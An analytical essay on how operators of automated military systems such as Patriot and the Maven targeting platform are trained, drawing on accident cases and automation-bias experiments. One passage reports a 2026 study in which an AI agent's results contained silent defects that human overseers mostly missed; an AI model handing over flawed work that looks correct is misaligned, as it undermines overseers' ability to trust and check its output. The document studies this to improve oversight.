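In January 2023 the Pentagon planned to train 90 to 100 Ukrainians on the Patriot system in a course lasting several months, according to Lopez's *Ukrainian Troops Headed to U.S. for Patriot Missile Training*. Defense News' *Ukrainian soldiers near finish of Patriot missile training in Oklahoma* (2023) reported that a group of 65 arrived at Fort Sill that month and finished in ten weeks. Pentagon press secretary Pat Ryder said the course was shortened because Russia was bombarding Ukraine and soldiers training in Oklahoma could not fight.

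Star-Advertiser's *Ukrainian soldiers almost done with Patriot missile training* reports that many of the soldiers had already used the S-300, an older Soviet-made air-defence system. These soldiers already knew how aircraft and missiles behave on a radar screen, and mainly had to learn how Patriot displays and handles them. NTSA, an association for the military training industry, reports that about 20 instructors taught the group, roughly one for every three students. The soldiers then went to Europe for further training on the two Patriot systems that Ukraine was about to receive, one American and one German-Dutch, according to Mind.ua's *US to send Patriot missile systems to Ukraine faster than originally planned*.

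A senior leader at Fort Sill said that the instructors had added the threats and conditions the Ukrainians would actually face to their shortened course, and that "normally we don't do that". This change may have mattered more than the course's length. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown had criticised Patriot training for leaving out the particular threats in Iraq. Twenty years later, the regular course apparently still had this gap.

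The American trainers were surprised at how fast the Ukrainians learned. One told reporters that the soldiers repaired a vehicle's coolant leak in about 20 minutes, although the normal process involves a formal request and a wait of several days. This is good evidence that they were resourceful, but we can infer little from it about whether they would doubt a track that the software had mislabelled, because someone can learn to operate a console quickly without learning when to distrust it.

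### Why course hours are hard to compare

A Maven course can be short because it teaches one tool to people who already have a profession, such as intelligence or logistics. A Patriot course also has to teach most of the profession, so the lengths of the two courses are not directly comparable.

On-the-job experience differs too. A trainee air traffic controller handles live traffic under supervision every day, and the people in the room know at once when two aircraft get too close. A Patriot trainee might spend the same four months watching a sky in which nothing hostile appears, and so make few real decisions and have little chance to learn how they turned out.

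Course length is also a poor guide to what each person has learned. According to Hawley and colleagues, the Army usually fixes the length in advance and moves everybody through at the same pace, so slower students finish without having mastered all the material. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams*, observed this in 2005 and 2006 in a unit preparing to test new Patriot software. The unit completed its training events, but its soldiers and crews did not meet their performance objectives.

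### What the Maven courses cover

In March 2026 the Army's centre for command training at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, was developing a standard eight-hour, hands-on course for soldiers who operate Maven, with a focus on practical use (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). Mike Clowser, who leads the training plan, said the Army was fielding Maven so fast that "we need to deliver training as quickly as possible".

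By June the operator course was down to six hours. Mission Command Center of Excellence's *MCCoE Maven Smart System training prepares 166th RSG for upcoming missions* (2026) describes how instructors taught it in Puerto Rico to twelve soldiers from a support unit who were about to switch to Maven. They learned to use maps and lay different kinds of data over them, and in a longer course for "builders" they learned to turn raw data into applications for the rest of the unit. The Army also provides a manual with 70 tutorial videos, a chatbot that answers questions about procedures, and a two-hour overview for senior leaders.

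The instructors also copied the displays of the unit the soldiers were going to replace, which put the soldiers months ahead of schedule. This passes on work efficiently, but a copied display can include an outdated data layer or a badly chosen filter, and the new users won't know why it is there.

The builder course lasts 40 hours over five days. *MTC instructors develop advanced Maven Smart System skills* (Stenson, 2026) describes a trial of the course in May for instructors from 11 Army training centres, who were expected to return and teach it to soldiers. Participants learned to bring data into Maven, transform it and display it, and finished with a project. One of the course's developers said graduates would be able to build applications and AI agents for their commanders. An operator may therefore have to judge the output of a tool that a colleague built after a week of training, as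 well as the output of Maven itself.

None of these three articles mentions a lesson on how Maven fails. They are short news items, and the instructors may teach more than the articles describe. But the topics listed are fairly specific, and all are things users can do with the software.

Hawley and colleagues cite the researchers John Lee and Katrina See, who recommend teaching operators how reliable a system is, what makes it unreliable, and in which situations this is likely to happen. For Maven, a lesson on failure could cover unfamiliar terrain, where a detection model may do worse, and the old records and missing warnings of the Minab case. This could take less than an hour. The hardest part to teach would be how reliable the system is, because the instructor would need error rates.

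These courses are not evidence of what the staff behind the Minab strike knew. The Army's first week of instruction for Maven trainers ended on 27 February, the day before the strike, so Central Command's targeting staff must have learned the system some other way. Also, the unit in Puerto Rico was a support unit, whose members use Maven to see where things are rather than to choose targets.

### What people learn in the unit

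Much of an operator's knowledge is specific to one site, so no school can teach it. An air-defence operator learns which airliners pass overhead every morning, which neighbouring radar tends to produce duplicate tracks, and whom to call at headquarters at night. These details help the operator judge whether the software's output is plausible.

Time in the workplace can also make a later course more effective. Hawley and colleagues report that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which trains US air traffic controllers, found that people who had first observed work at a control centre moved through training faster and failed less often. One likely reason is that they could connect each new rule to something they had seen. People who chose to observe may also have been more motivated to begin with.

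Crews also learn to work together in the unit. Each member learns what the others usually notice, what they tend to miss and how they sound when worried. Hawley and Mares stress that a group of skilled individuals does not automatically become a skilled crew. The *Gettysburg* case supports this, because its crew lacked, among other things, time working with the carrier.

Hawley and Mares endorse the view that most of the critical learning for a job happens on the job. That may well be right for ordinary work, but it is much less convincing for the rare occasions when the software is wrong.

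### Why shifts seldom teach rare failures

Longer service is an unreliable way to learn about rare faults. Suppose, for illustration, that a fault appears on one shift in 500. A new operator who works 80 shifts during four months in the unit has a 1 − (499/500)⁸⁰, or about 15 per cent, chance of encountering it at least once. If the operator stays for 16 months and works 320 shifts, the chance rises to about 47 per cent.

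Operators who do encounter a software error may not notice it. If an operator in peacetime accepts a wrong label, the aircraft usually flies on and disappears from the screen, and nobody tells the operator about the mistake. Operators then start the next shift trusting the software slightly more. The same problem occurs in target selection when a command shares its findings with only a few officers, as happened after the Minab strike.

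Simulators can supply the missing cases, but crews learn from them only if somebody explains the results. Hawley and colleagues found that much of the unit training they observed resembled free play, in which a crew runs through an air battle without close supervision. A crew that shoots down the wrong aircraft in free play might learn only that it lost points. They contrast free play with deliberate practice, in which an expert watches, corrects the trainee immediately and explains why a decision was good or bad.

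On-the-job training also depends on the expert being right about the system. Trainees who get no explanation of how a system works will make up their own, which may be wrong. Hawley and colleagues found that units often assumed any experienced soldier could train others. However, an experienced soldier may never have seen the system make a mistake, and can then sincerely teach newcomers that it is always right.

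Automation often makes it harder to learn on the job, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983. A beginner on a manual system starts with easy cases and gradually takes on harder ones. Automated software handles the easy cases, so the operator may get little practice before having to intervene in a difficult one.

### Rote drills

The US Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" instead of high-level judgment. Drills work well for setting up a launcher, which takes the same steps in the same order each time, but in an air battle the next step depends on what has just appeared on the screen. Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could pass every task on the list and still be "clueless" about how to fight the battle.

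Realistic exercises are only a partial answer because they become less useful with repetition. Hawley and colleagues estimate that after a group has run the same scenario about three times, people recognise it and start playing to beat the exercise. A unit therefore needs a steady supply of new scenarios, and people with the time and knowledge to write them.

Adding past accidents to the exercises can have the same drawback. Jens Rasmussen, whose classification of skills the first section described, warned that an abnormal event becomes routine once people have practised it enough. A crew could become good at recognising a Tornado that looks like an anti-radiation missile but be no better prepared for a different kind of mistake. This would explain why errors came back in later Patriot tests when events departed from the script.

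The problem seems to have lasted. *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems* (Cobb, Brent and colleagues, 2014) found that the Army still built Patriot training from lists of individual tasks 11 years after the shootdowns. Cobb and colleagues blame the way the Army plans its courses. Analysts divide a mission into jobs, tasks and steps, and lose sight of how crew members depend on one another and when they should doubt the system. Cobb and colleagues also repeat Hawley's warning that routine drills reinforce automation bias. They reviewed earlier studies and watched training but did not test operators, so their argument about drills still needs the experimental evidence that the next section covers.

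### Moving people between jobs

Crews lose experience when members leave. Hawley and Mares describe a Patriot battalion that gave new soldiers 180 days to pass the entry-level standard for crews, which some experts called a "learners permit", and 270 days to finish advanced training. Suppose a crew has three members who arrive at staggered times and each stay for two years. One would leave about every eight months, or 243 days, so the crew would lose a member before a newcomer had time to finish advanced training.

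The FAA assumes that local knowledge does not transfer, so a qualified controller who moves to another centre starts on-the-job training again, though an experienced person may get through it faster. Many US Army pilots are warrant officers, who stay in flying jobs throughout their careers, while other officers move on to staff and command posts. Hawley and colleagues would like Patriot operators to have careers like those of the warrant officers.

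Training in crew coordination is a cheaper partial remedy. Crews practise sharing information, backing each other up and saying so when something looks wrong. Hawley and Mares cite research on Army aircrews which found that this training improved performance about as much as keeping the same people together. If the result also holds for missile crews, a unit could tolerate more turnover than Hawley's other arguments suggest, as long as each newcomer already knows the equipment well.

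### The collision of the *John S. McCain*

The best-documented case of sailors learning an automated console informally involves a ship's steering rather than its weapons. Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with the tanker *Alnic MC* near Singapore, although the destroyer's steering had worked the whole time. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

The U.S. Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* describes the last five minutes before the McCain's collision. At 5:19 the captain noticed that the helmsman was struggling to steer and control the speed at the same time. He told the crew to leave the steering where it was and move the speed control to the next station, called the lee helm. Somebody moved the steering as well, and nobody realised. The helmsman had been holding the rudder slightly to the right to compensate for a current.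 The transfer centred the rudder, the ship began to drift left, and the helmsman reported that he had lost steering.

The captain then ordered the ship to slow down. The transfer had also unlinked the throttles of the two propellers, so the sailor at the lee helm slowed only the left one. The right propeller kept its speed for another 68 seconds and pushed the ship further left. Sailors at a backup station in the stern took over the steering without first checking the rudder setting, which was 33 degrees left. At about 5:24 the destroyer crossed in front of the tanker.

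#### Who had taught whom

Several of the sailors at the controls were on loan from the cruiser *Antietam*, whose steering system was significantly different from the *McCain*'s. According to Navy Times' *Sailors driving the McCain were not qualified to be on watch* (2017), they had come to gain experience while their ship was under repair after running aground. The watch list showed two of them as qualified, but the dates beside their names were the dates they had arrived.

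A third, the sailor at the lee helm, had qualified on the *McCain* about eight weeks before the collision. But the ship's checklist did not require anyone to demonstrate a transfer of control between stations, according to *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, Soule's summary of the official findings. The sailor could therefore qualify without showing that he could do what the captain asked of him that morning.

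More experienced people had the same gap in knowledge. The U.S. Navy found that the people responsible for training the bridge crew did not know the system well enough, and that the most senior officer in charge of training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles. A newcomer might not have learned the procedure even by asking them, and Soule reports that the ship's written instructions did not explain how to move steering from one bridge station to another.

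The crew's usual way of running the system also removed a safeguard. *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, explains that the ship was steering in "backup manual" mode, which lets one station take control by itself. In the normal computer-assisted mode, sailors at two stations have to act. The captain told investigators he believed the backup mode gave a more direct connection, and that captains of other ships had told him they preferred it too. So the habit had spread by word of mouth among some of the Navy's most experienced officers, even though the written guidance recommended the computer-assisted mode.

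#### Two drills

The ship had an emergency procedure for loss of steering, and the first step was to press an override button. The helmsman did not press it because he wrongly thought it would transfer steering to the stern. The officer in charge of the watch skipped the step because she wrongly believed the system was already in the mode the button would select. PassageMaker, a boating magazine, reports the NTSB's finding that pressing the button would have restored control and probably prevented the collision.

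Below deck, water filled a sleeping compartment in less than a minute. One of the two sailors who got out had to swim underwater through debris and feel his way towards the exit. He said that practising escaping blindfolded when he joined the ship was essential to his survival.

These two cases support drills, because the right action was the same every time and the sailors had no time to work it out. The board of inquiry's objection applies to the air battle, where a crew first has to find out what kind of situation it is in, so operators also need varied practice with feedback. If the captain had drilled his crew on the override button, he might have saved the ship, but more drilling would not have helped the crew that fired at the Tornado.

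#### How far the case applies to weapons

The sailors on the *McCain* lost track of which station controlled what. Their error closely resembles that of the Patriot officer who ordered launchers to "ready" without thinking about the automatic mode. The Minab case is less similar, because the staff there understood their controls but had an incorrect record.

Training was only part of the cause. Soule reports that the 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous day, and the strait was crowded. The system's design let one person move the steering by accident. Other destroyers had the same console and did not collide, so one collision cannot show how often informal training leads to errors. It does show how a wrong belief can pass through a chain of teachers unnoticed, because the ship steers well on most days.

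Naval Safety Command's *USS John S. McCain (DDG 56) Collision* warns that many weapons and control systems in the fleet exist in several versions, and that a sailor qualified on one may not be able to operate another safely. It adds that upgrading a ship can create the same problem. A sailor on the *McCain* encountered an unfamiliar console after changing ships, but an overnight update may present a Maven user with one.

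### The case for short courses

Frequent software updates are a fairly good argument for short courses. A four-month course teaches the software as it was when the instructors wrote the lessons, so some of what students memorise will soon be out of date. A six-hour course is much easier to rewrite and repeat. A soldier who took an updated course every three months would spend only 24 hours a year on it.

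Better interfaces help too. If the Army's new artillery software really needs 80 fewer hours of training, instructors could use some of that time to teach operators when the software goes wrong, although nothing in the published plans suggests they will.

Urgency can also outweigh the benefits of a longer course. Without the ten-week course, Ukraine would have had no Patriot crews that spring. A unit that is about to deploy with Maven is probably safer after six hours of instruction than after none. Cobb and colleagues report pressure across the US armed forces to shorten school training, partly to save money and partly because units need people sooner.

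These are good reasons for a short first course, but they don't justify making it the only one. The Israeli system alternated between courses and time in the unit, and the FAA's experience suggests that people learn more from a course once they have seen the job. A Maven operator could take the six-hour course, use the software for a few months and then return for a day of training on cases it got wrong. By then they would know enough about its ordinary output to recognise what was odd about each case. But the Army would first have to record the errors that units find and send them to the instructors.

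## Why operators miss the software's errors, and whether training helps

A day of retraining on cases that Maven got wrong is worth the time only if it helps operators catch the next error. Psychologists have tested this kind of training, mostly on students in simulators. Students who had seen a computer aid fail caught its next failure far more often than students who had only been told it might fail, but the benefit did not carry over to a different kind of failure.

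### How many errors get through

The expected number of uncaught errors is N × e × (1 − d), where N is the number of outputs the software produces, e is the share that are wrong, and d is the share of wrong outputs that operators catch. For example, if a platform proposes 1,000 targets, 2 per cent are wrong, and operators catch half of those, then 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 wrong targets get through. These numbers are illustrative because the real ones for systems like Maven are not public.

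If the platform lets the same staff handle 10,000 targets and the rates stay the same, 100 wrong ones get through. The number would probably be higher, because the staff would have less time for each target and would catch a smaller share of the errors.

More accurate software helps less if operators respond by checking less. Halving the error rate to 1 per cent cuts uncaught errors from ten to five if operators still catch half. If they stop checking, ten errors get through, as many as before. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier experiments, which reported that people made significantly more errors of this kind with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

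The detection rate also depends on where the errors come from. Suppose operators catch half of the errors when they have independent evidence, and none when the error is in a record that both they and the software use. If four in five errors are in shared records, operators catch only 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent of all errors, and 18 of the 20 wrong targets get through. An analyst who checks a recommendation against the database it came from will find that the two agree, as they did at Minab, and may become more confident in the recommendation. More practice with the software cannot fix this, because the analyst needs a second source and the habit of checking it.

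### Why attention and doubt fade

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites experiments showing that after about half an hour, even a highly motivated person can no longer effectively watch a screen on which almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

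Automation bias is a different problem, since it can affect an operator who is wide awake. Researchers divide the resulting mistakes into omission errors, where the operator does nothing about a problem because the software gave no alert, and commission errors, where the operator follows wrong advice. If the officials who spoke to Bloomberg are right, the staff behind the Minab strike made both kinds of error by trusting Maven's recommendation and its lack of a warning.

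In an early experiment, 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that those with the aid had a much lower response rate than those who relied only on their instruments. A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and teams as well as individuals. It also found that people fail to monitor automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, which is normal in a command post.

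Operators can also lose situational awareness. Under the common definition that Hawley and colleagues use, a person with situational awareness perceives what is around them, understands what it means and can project what will happen next. People who control a process by hand build this awareness as they work. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process is doing. An operator who has to take over from a computer in a hurry has no such time and must decide with very little information. The sailors who took over the watch on the *Gettysburg* as the jets were returning were in a similar position.

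### Bainbridge's argument about practice

The fourth cause is loss of skill. In Bainbridge's account, the designer regards people as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator is left with whatever the designer could not automate, which usually includes taking over when the automation fails. Taking over requires skill with the controls and a good understanding of the process. People acquire both by doing the work and seeing the results, and both fade without use. An operator who was once experienced but has only watched the computer for a long time may therefore no longer have the skill or understanding to take over.

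That operator then has to take over when something has already gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. The problem may go unnoticed under the first people to supervise such a system because, unlike their successors, they learned to do the work by hand.

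Bainbridge also argues that monitoring can be an "impossible task". If an organisation installed a computer because it makes decisions better and faster than people, a person cannot check in real time whether the computer is following its rules correctly, and can at most judge whether a decision looks acceptable. Hawley and colleagues apply this argument to air defence and call the problem the Catch-22 of human supervisory control.

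The argument fits Patriot well, since nobody can work out a ballistic missile's path by hand in the time available. It fits target selection less well. Maven merges data much faster than an analyst can, but an analyst can easily recognise a painted sports field in a photograph, a check that nobody made at Minab.

### What a wrong diagnosis did to trained students

Researchers in Berlin tested several of these ideas with a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. The system runs by itself until a part breaks, such as a valve or a sensor. The operator then has to find the cause, order the right repair and keep the cabin's air within limits, while also doing two small side tasks. An automated aid can raise the alarm and suggest a diagnosis. To check the diagnosis, the operator clicks on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds.

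*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes an experiment with 56 engineering students. On the first day, the students spent four and a half hours learning to diagnose every fault by hand, and all of them passed a test. The researchers then divided them into four groups of 14. One group worked without an aid, and the other three had aids that did progressively more of the work. The researchers told everyone with an aid that it was not perfect and that they should check its diagnoses.

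The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. On that fault, 18 of the 42 students with an aid (43 per cent) followed the wrong diagnosis. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 identified the same fault correctly, so most of the students who got it wrong could probably have identified it without the aid.

The aid still reduced errors overall. Students without it diagnosed about 91 per cent of the routine faults correctly, while those with it diagnosed nearly all of them correctly. Across all 19 faults, students averaged about 1.7 wrong diagnoses without the aid and about 0.4 with it. An army that removed its software to cure automation bias could easily end up with more errors. However, people working without software tend to make errors on different cases, whereas a software fault can lead many crews to make the same error at once.

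The experiment also bears on the artillery school's hope that soldiers who know the charts will understand what the computer is doing. The Berlin students had first learned the manual method and shown that they knew it, but many still accepted a diagnosis that the readings contradicted. Manual skill makes a check possible, and the group without an aid showed how well it can work, but people with the skill don't always use it when an answer is already on the screen.

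#### Skill loss after two hours

The researchers switched the aids off for the last 40 minutes to see what the students had forgotten. Students whose aid had carried out the repairs and controlled the system for them were slightly worse at keeping the oxygen level in range than at the start, while the other two aided groups had improved. No group had become worse at diagnosing faults.

This gives Bainbridge some support on manual control but none on diagnosis, the skill that matters more for catching errors. However, the students had used the aid for only two hours. A soldier who has not plotted a fire mission by hand for two years could well have lost more skill.

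#### Looking without seeing

The students' clicks showed that 11 of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to recognize the error. They spent about as long on each reading as they did when the aid was right. The students who caught the error slowed down, presumably because they noticed that something did not fit.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that the 11 had looked at the numbers without taking them in. In a second experiment, they stopped the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had just seen. Eleven students in this experiment had accepted the diagnosis, and six of them had skipped part of the check. The other five had opened everything, but four of them seemed to have been barely aware of what they were looking at.

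A supervisor therefore can't rely on a log that shows an analyst opened the latest satellite image. The supervisor would learn more by asking what the analyst saw in the image, or by having them describe the building before they read its label in the database.

Students also checked less thoroughly as checking got harder. They looked at 98 per cent of the readings they needed for the simplest faults, and completed 91 per cent of the steps for the most complex ones, which they could confirm only by also trying out a control. Most target checks take far more effort than a few clicks.

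### Warning trainees or letting them see a failure

Telling trainees that the software can fail takes a minute, but building a realistic failure into an exercise takes longer. In 2008, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of failures. They trained 24 engineering students on an earlier version of the same simulator and had to exclude one. All the students heard that the aid could fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the other half, it missed two faults out of ten, and the experimenter made sure afterwards that they knew about the misses.

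In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Eight of the ten students who had only received the warning (80 per cent) overlooked that fault until the system was in a critical state, compared with two of the eleven (18 per cent) who had seen the aid miss faults in training. The second group had also been looking at the system more often while no alarm was showing, clicking 19 times a minute against 14.

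When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the difference between the groups almost disappeared, with 22 per cent of one and 18 per cent of the other overlooking it. The warned students had apparently learned from the first miss what the others had learned in training. On a weapon system, the first miss may involve a friendly aircraft, so it is much better for operators to experience it in an exercise.

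In a larger experiment, reported in *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found a similar effect for wrong diagnoses. The 88 students were the same ones whom the researchers questioned about what they had seen, and all of them had heard the warning. For half of them, the aid got its first diagnosis wrong. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 2 of those 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the other 44.

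| Failure in the test | Accepted or overlooked it after a warning only | Accepted or overlooked it after also seeing a failure |
|---|---|---|
| First missed alarm (Bahner and colleagues) | 80% | 18% |
| Second missed alarm (Bahner and colleagues) | 22% | 18% |
| Wrong diagnosis (Reichenbach and colleagues) | 20% | 5% |

Both results favour practice over warnings, but they are rough. The second experiment's difference depends on 11 mistakes in total, and both experiments come from one laboratory and used one simulator. In that laboratory's earlier experiments, about 20 to 75 per cent of students followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with 12.5 per cent of these 88 students. Because the rate varies this much even among similar people doing nearly the same task, there is no standard detection rate to put into the formula.

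*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states more pessimistically that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. If "prevent" means "eliminate", this is consistent with the Berlin results, because some students in nearly every group still made the mistake. But reducing the share of missed errors from 20 to 5 per cent would be very valuable to an air-defence unit. In the earlier example of 1,000 targets, it would cut the number of uncaught errors from four to one.

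### Whether the lesson carries over to a new kind of failure

Bahner and colleagues ended their test with a false diagnosis, the first their students had seen. About 74 per cent accepted it, and having seen missed alarms in training made no difference. In an earlier experiment in the same laboratory, trainees who had seen false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully, but did not look at the system any more often when no alarm was showing.

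This is sensible up to a point. The students had learned that one function of the aid was unreliable and did not assume the same of the others, just as someone whose satellite navigation gives bad arrival times has no particular reason to distrust its map. But it means that one dramatic failure in a training exercise isn't enough, and Bahner and colleagues recommend that training cover every function and the ways each can fail.

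For a Patriot crew, this might mean separate exercises on a misclassified aircraft, a false track and a faulty IFF receiver. Maven has more functions, and their failures are less alike. An analyst who has seen a detection model mislabel a truck may still trust a language model's summary completely. A six-hour course could include one example for each function, but probably not much practice with any of them.

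Bainbridge pointed out that operators cannot use a simulator to practice for failures nobody has thought of, and argued that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies for working through a problem with the information available, rather than responses to particular faults. Klein and Pierce, cited by Hawley, use the word "experiosclerosis" for the condition of crews whose mastery of routines makes them overconfident and restricts them in combat.

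As a general strategy, a targeting analyst could ask what each output would look like if it were wrong, and where the error would show. This is plausible, but the Berlin experiments did not test it, and their results are a reason not to assume that a general habit will form by itself.

### How long the effect lasts

In Reichenbach and colleagues' experiment, students who had seen the aid fail early on checked 97 per cent of the necessary readings, against 92 per cent for the others. The first group kept checking more throughout the two-hour session, even though their trust in the aid slowly recovered as it got later diagnoses right.

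A newer experiment, reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), found a much shorter effect among people overseeing an AI agent that did work for them. Some of the agent's results contained silent defects, meaning errors with no visible sign. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the task came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had completed one task correctly in between. These numbers are small, and the paper describes the evidence as suggestive.

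The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their different results. The Berlin students had hours of training, knew which readings to open and could confirm most diagnoses with two to four of them. A person reviewing an agent's finished work may not know where a defect would be, so after a failure they may only look harder for a while. If so, a failure during training has a lasting effect only when people also learn a specific check to make.

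Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* were also often very confident just after missing a defect, and seeing the previous round's results did not correct this. So showing a class its results at the end of an exercise may not change much. The Berlin experimenters went through the missed faults with their trainees after every 20 minutes of practice, which may have worked better because the events were still fresh.

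Neither experiment followed people for weeks or months. A Patriot operator might take a course in spring and first see a serious misclassification in autumn, and there is no good reason to assume that an effect measured over two hours would last that long. Units could repeat the exercises, but how often they would need to is unknown.

### Rejecting outputs that are correct

An operator who has learned to distrust the software may also reject good advice. In the example with 1,000 targets, 980 are correct. If operators catch ten of the wrong ones but also reject 5 per cent of the correct ones, or 49 targets, only 10 of their 59 rejections (about one in six) are justified. That may be acceptable for a planned strike, because staff can look at a rejected target again the next day, but a crew that rejects a real missile may not get a chance to look again.

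The Berlin results weakly suggest that warning operators about errors does little harm. Students who had heard that the aid was imperfect still got nearly every routine fault right with its help, so they can't have rejected many correct diagnoses. Students who had seen an early failure trusted the aid less but did not take noticeably longer to decide. However, each of them saw only one or two failures. Bainbridge warned that if a computer were made to fail often to keep operators alert, they would stop trusting it. She also mentions a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

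#### The *Vincennes* and the Navy's response

The *Vincennes* is the best-known case in which a crew went against a system that was working. On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the cruiser shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigators found that Aegis had recorded the airliner climbing, while members of the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. At least some of them seem to have misread or misremembered the data under stress, rather than considered it and decided that the computer was wrong. This does not quite match the account by Kahn and colleagues, in which the crew overruled the system's identification of the aircraft.

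That crew needed somebody to read the altitude again and say out loud that it was going up. More scepticism towards the software would not have helped. The Navy responded with a research programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, which during the 1990s studied how teams in a ship's combat centre share information and correct one another, and how to train them to do it.

That emphasis on teams still looks right. The *Gettysburg*'s crew trusted its equipment too much and the *Vincennes*'s crew misjudged what its equipment showed, but in both cases a colleague with the right information could have prevented the shot by speaking up and insisting. The Navy's investigators found too little "forceful backup" on the *Gettysburg* 36 years after the *Vincennes* shootdown, so the crew of at least one cruiser had not fully learned the lesson.

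### Experiments with military advice

Only a few experiments have used anything like a military decision. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the advice was right.

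People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. If the same effect applied to weapons operators, a short course could be worse than none, because it might make them more confident without teaching them the software's limits.

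The experiment is weak evidence for such a conclusion. It measured general background in AI, such as programming experience and having read about AI in the news, and did not train anybody on a particular system. A change of answer counted the same whether the advice was right or wrong, so the 25 per cent is not an error rate. The task was also very hard. Participants averaged 2.65 right answers in five practice rounds, when guessing would have given 2.5, so they had good reason to take advice.

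In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same task with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They report that cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. The difference remained after they adjusted for practice scores, AI background, age and sex. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when told the AI had been extensively tested. The description made little difference to the public's answers.

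The two percentages look low partly because they seem to include the trials in which the AI was right. Each cadet completed five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved an AI, which should give about 524 easy trials with an AI, close to the 516 that the paper analyses. If the AI was wrong in about half of them, cadets followed its wrong advice roughly 8 per cent of the time and the public 18 per cent. The paper's adjusted estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

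This matters more for the other main result, that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and the public in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals do not fit that description. If the count includes trials in which the AI agreed with the first answer, a cadet whose first answer was right and who kept it would count as having rejected good advice. The 44.4 per cent would then greatly overstate how often cadets distrusted the AI when it could have helped them.

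The comparison also cannot show that military training made the difference, because nobody assigned people to West Point at random. The cadets took the survey three years after the public did, received a little course credit for it, and were much better at the task, getting 77 per cent right during practice against the public's 52 per cent. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the cause. They also point out that the experiment could not measure omission errors, because participants always received advice before they could reconsider. The missing warnings at Minab and the silent IFF receiver on the *Gettysburg* led to omission errors.

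### How far this applies to crews under fire

The Berlin students are a better match for some military operators than they might seem. They were young, had not used the system before, and had received about as much instruction as a soldier gets in the six-hour Maven course. The time pressure was also fairly realistic. Students with an aid took 21 to 28 seconds on average to identify a fault, less than the minute or so the Tornado's attackers had.

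The stakes were unrealistically low, since the students received 40 or 70 euros and ordering the wrong repair harmed no one. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that stakes matter. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all used experts who did tasks from their own field. Three of the nine also did so, and they found much weaker effects. Five of the nine recruited paid online workers, who had little reason to spend time on each answer.

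However, experts can also be misled by an AI's errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and members of the public made decisions about tutoring with the help of an AI. When the AI's label was wrong, the tutors were wrong 66 per cent of the time and the public 75.5 per cent, a small gap given the tutors' experience with this kind of work. Participants who saw no AI suggestion made significantly fewer mistakes on the same questions.

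A crew that believes a missile is coming towards it has plenty of motivation. But fear and noise make it harder to think, and the *Vincennes* incident suggests that they can make people misread even simple information. A threatened crew might therefore check more carefully than a student or much less carefully, and these experiments give no good way to tell which.

Errors are also much rarer in real use than in the experiments, where the aid failed after 5 to 20 correct diagnoses. A Patriot operator may see thousands of correct tracks before a wrong one. Reichenbach and colleagues found no sign that students were more gullible after 20 correct diagnoses than after five, but Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention suggests that operators would do worse over a much longer run. The laboratory detection rates are therefore probably too high for a quiet shift, even if seeing a failure does help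 more than hearing about one.

Errors like those of 2003 recurred in later Patriot tests, even after the Army had added such incidents to its training. This is the closest thing to a field test of the Berlin results. The Patriot tests had no comparison group, and crews may have had other problems, but the recurrence is what one would expect if operators learn to catch the failures they have seen and not much more.

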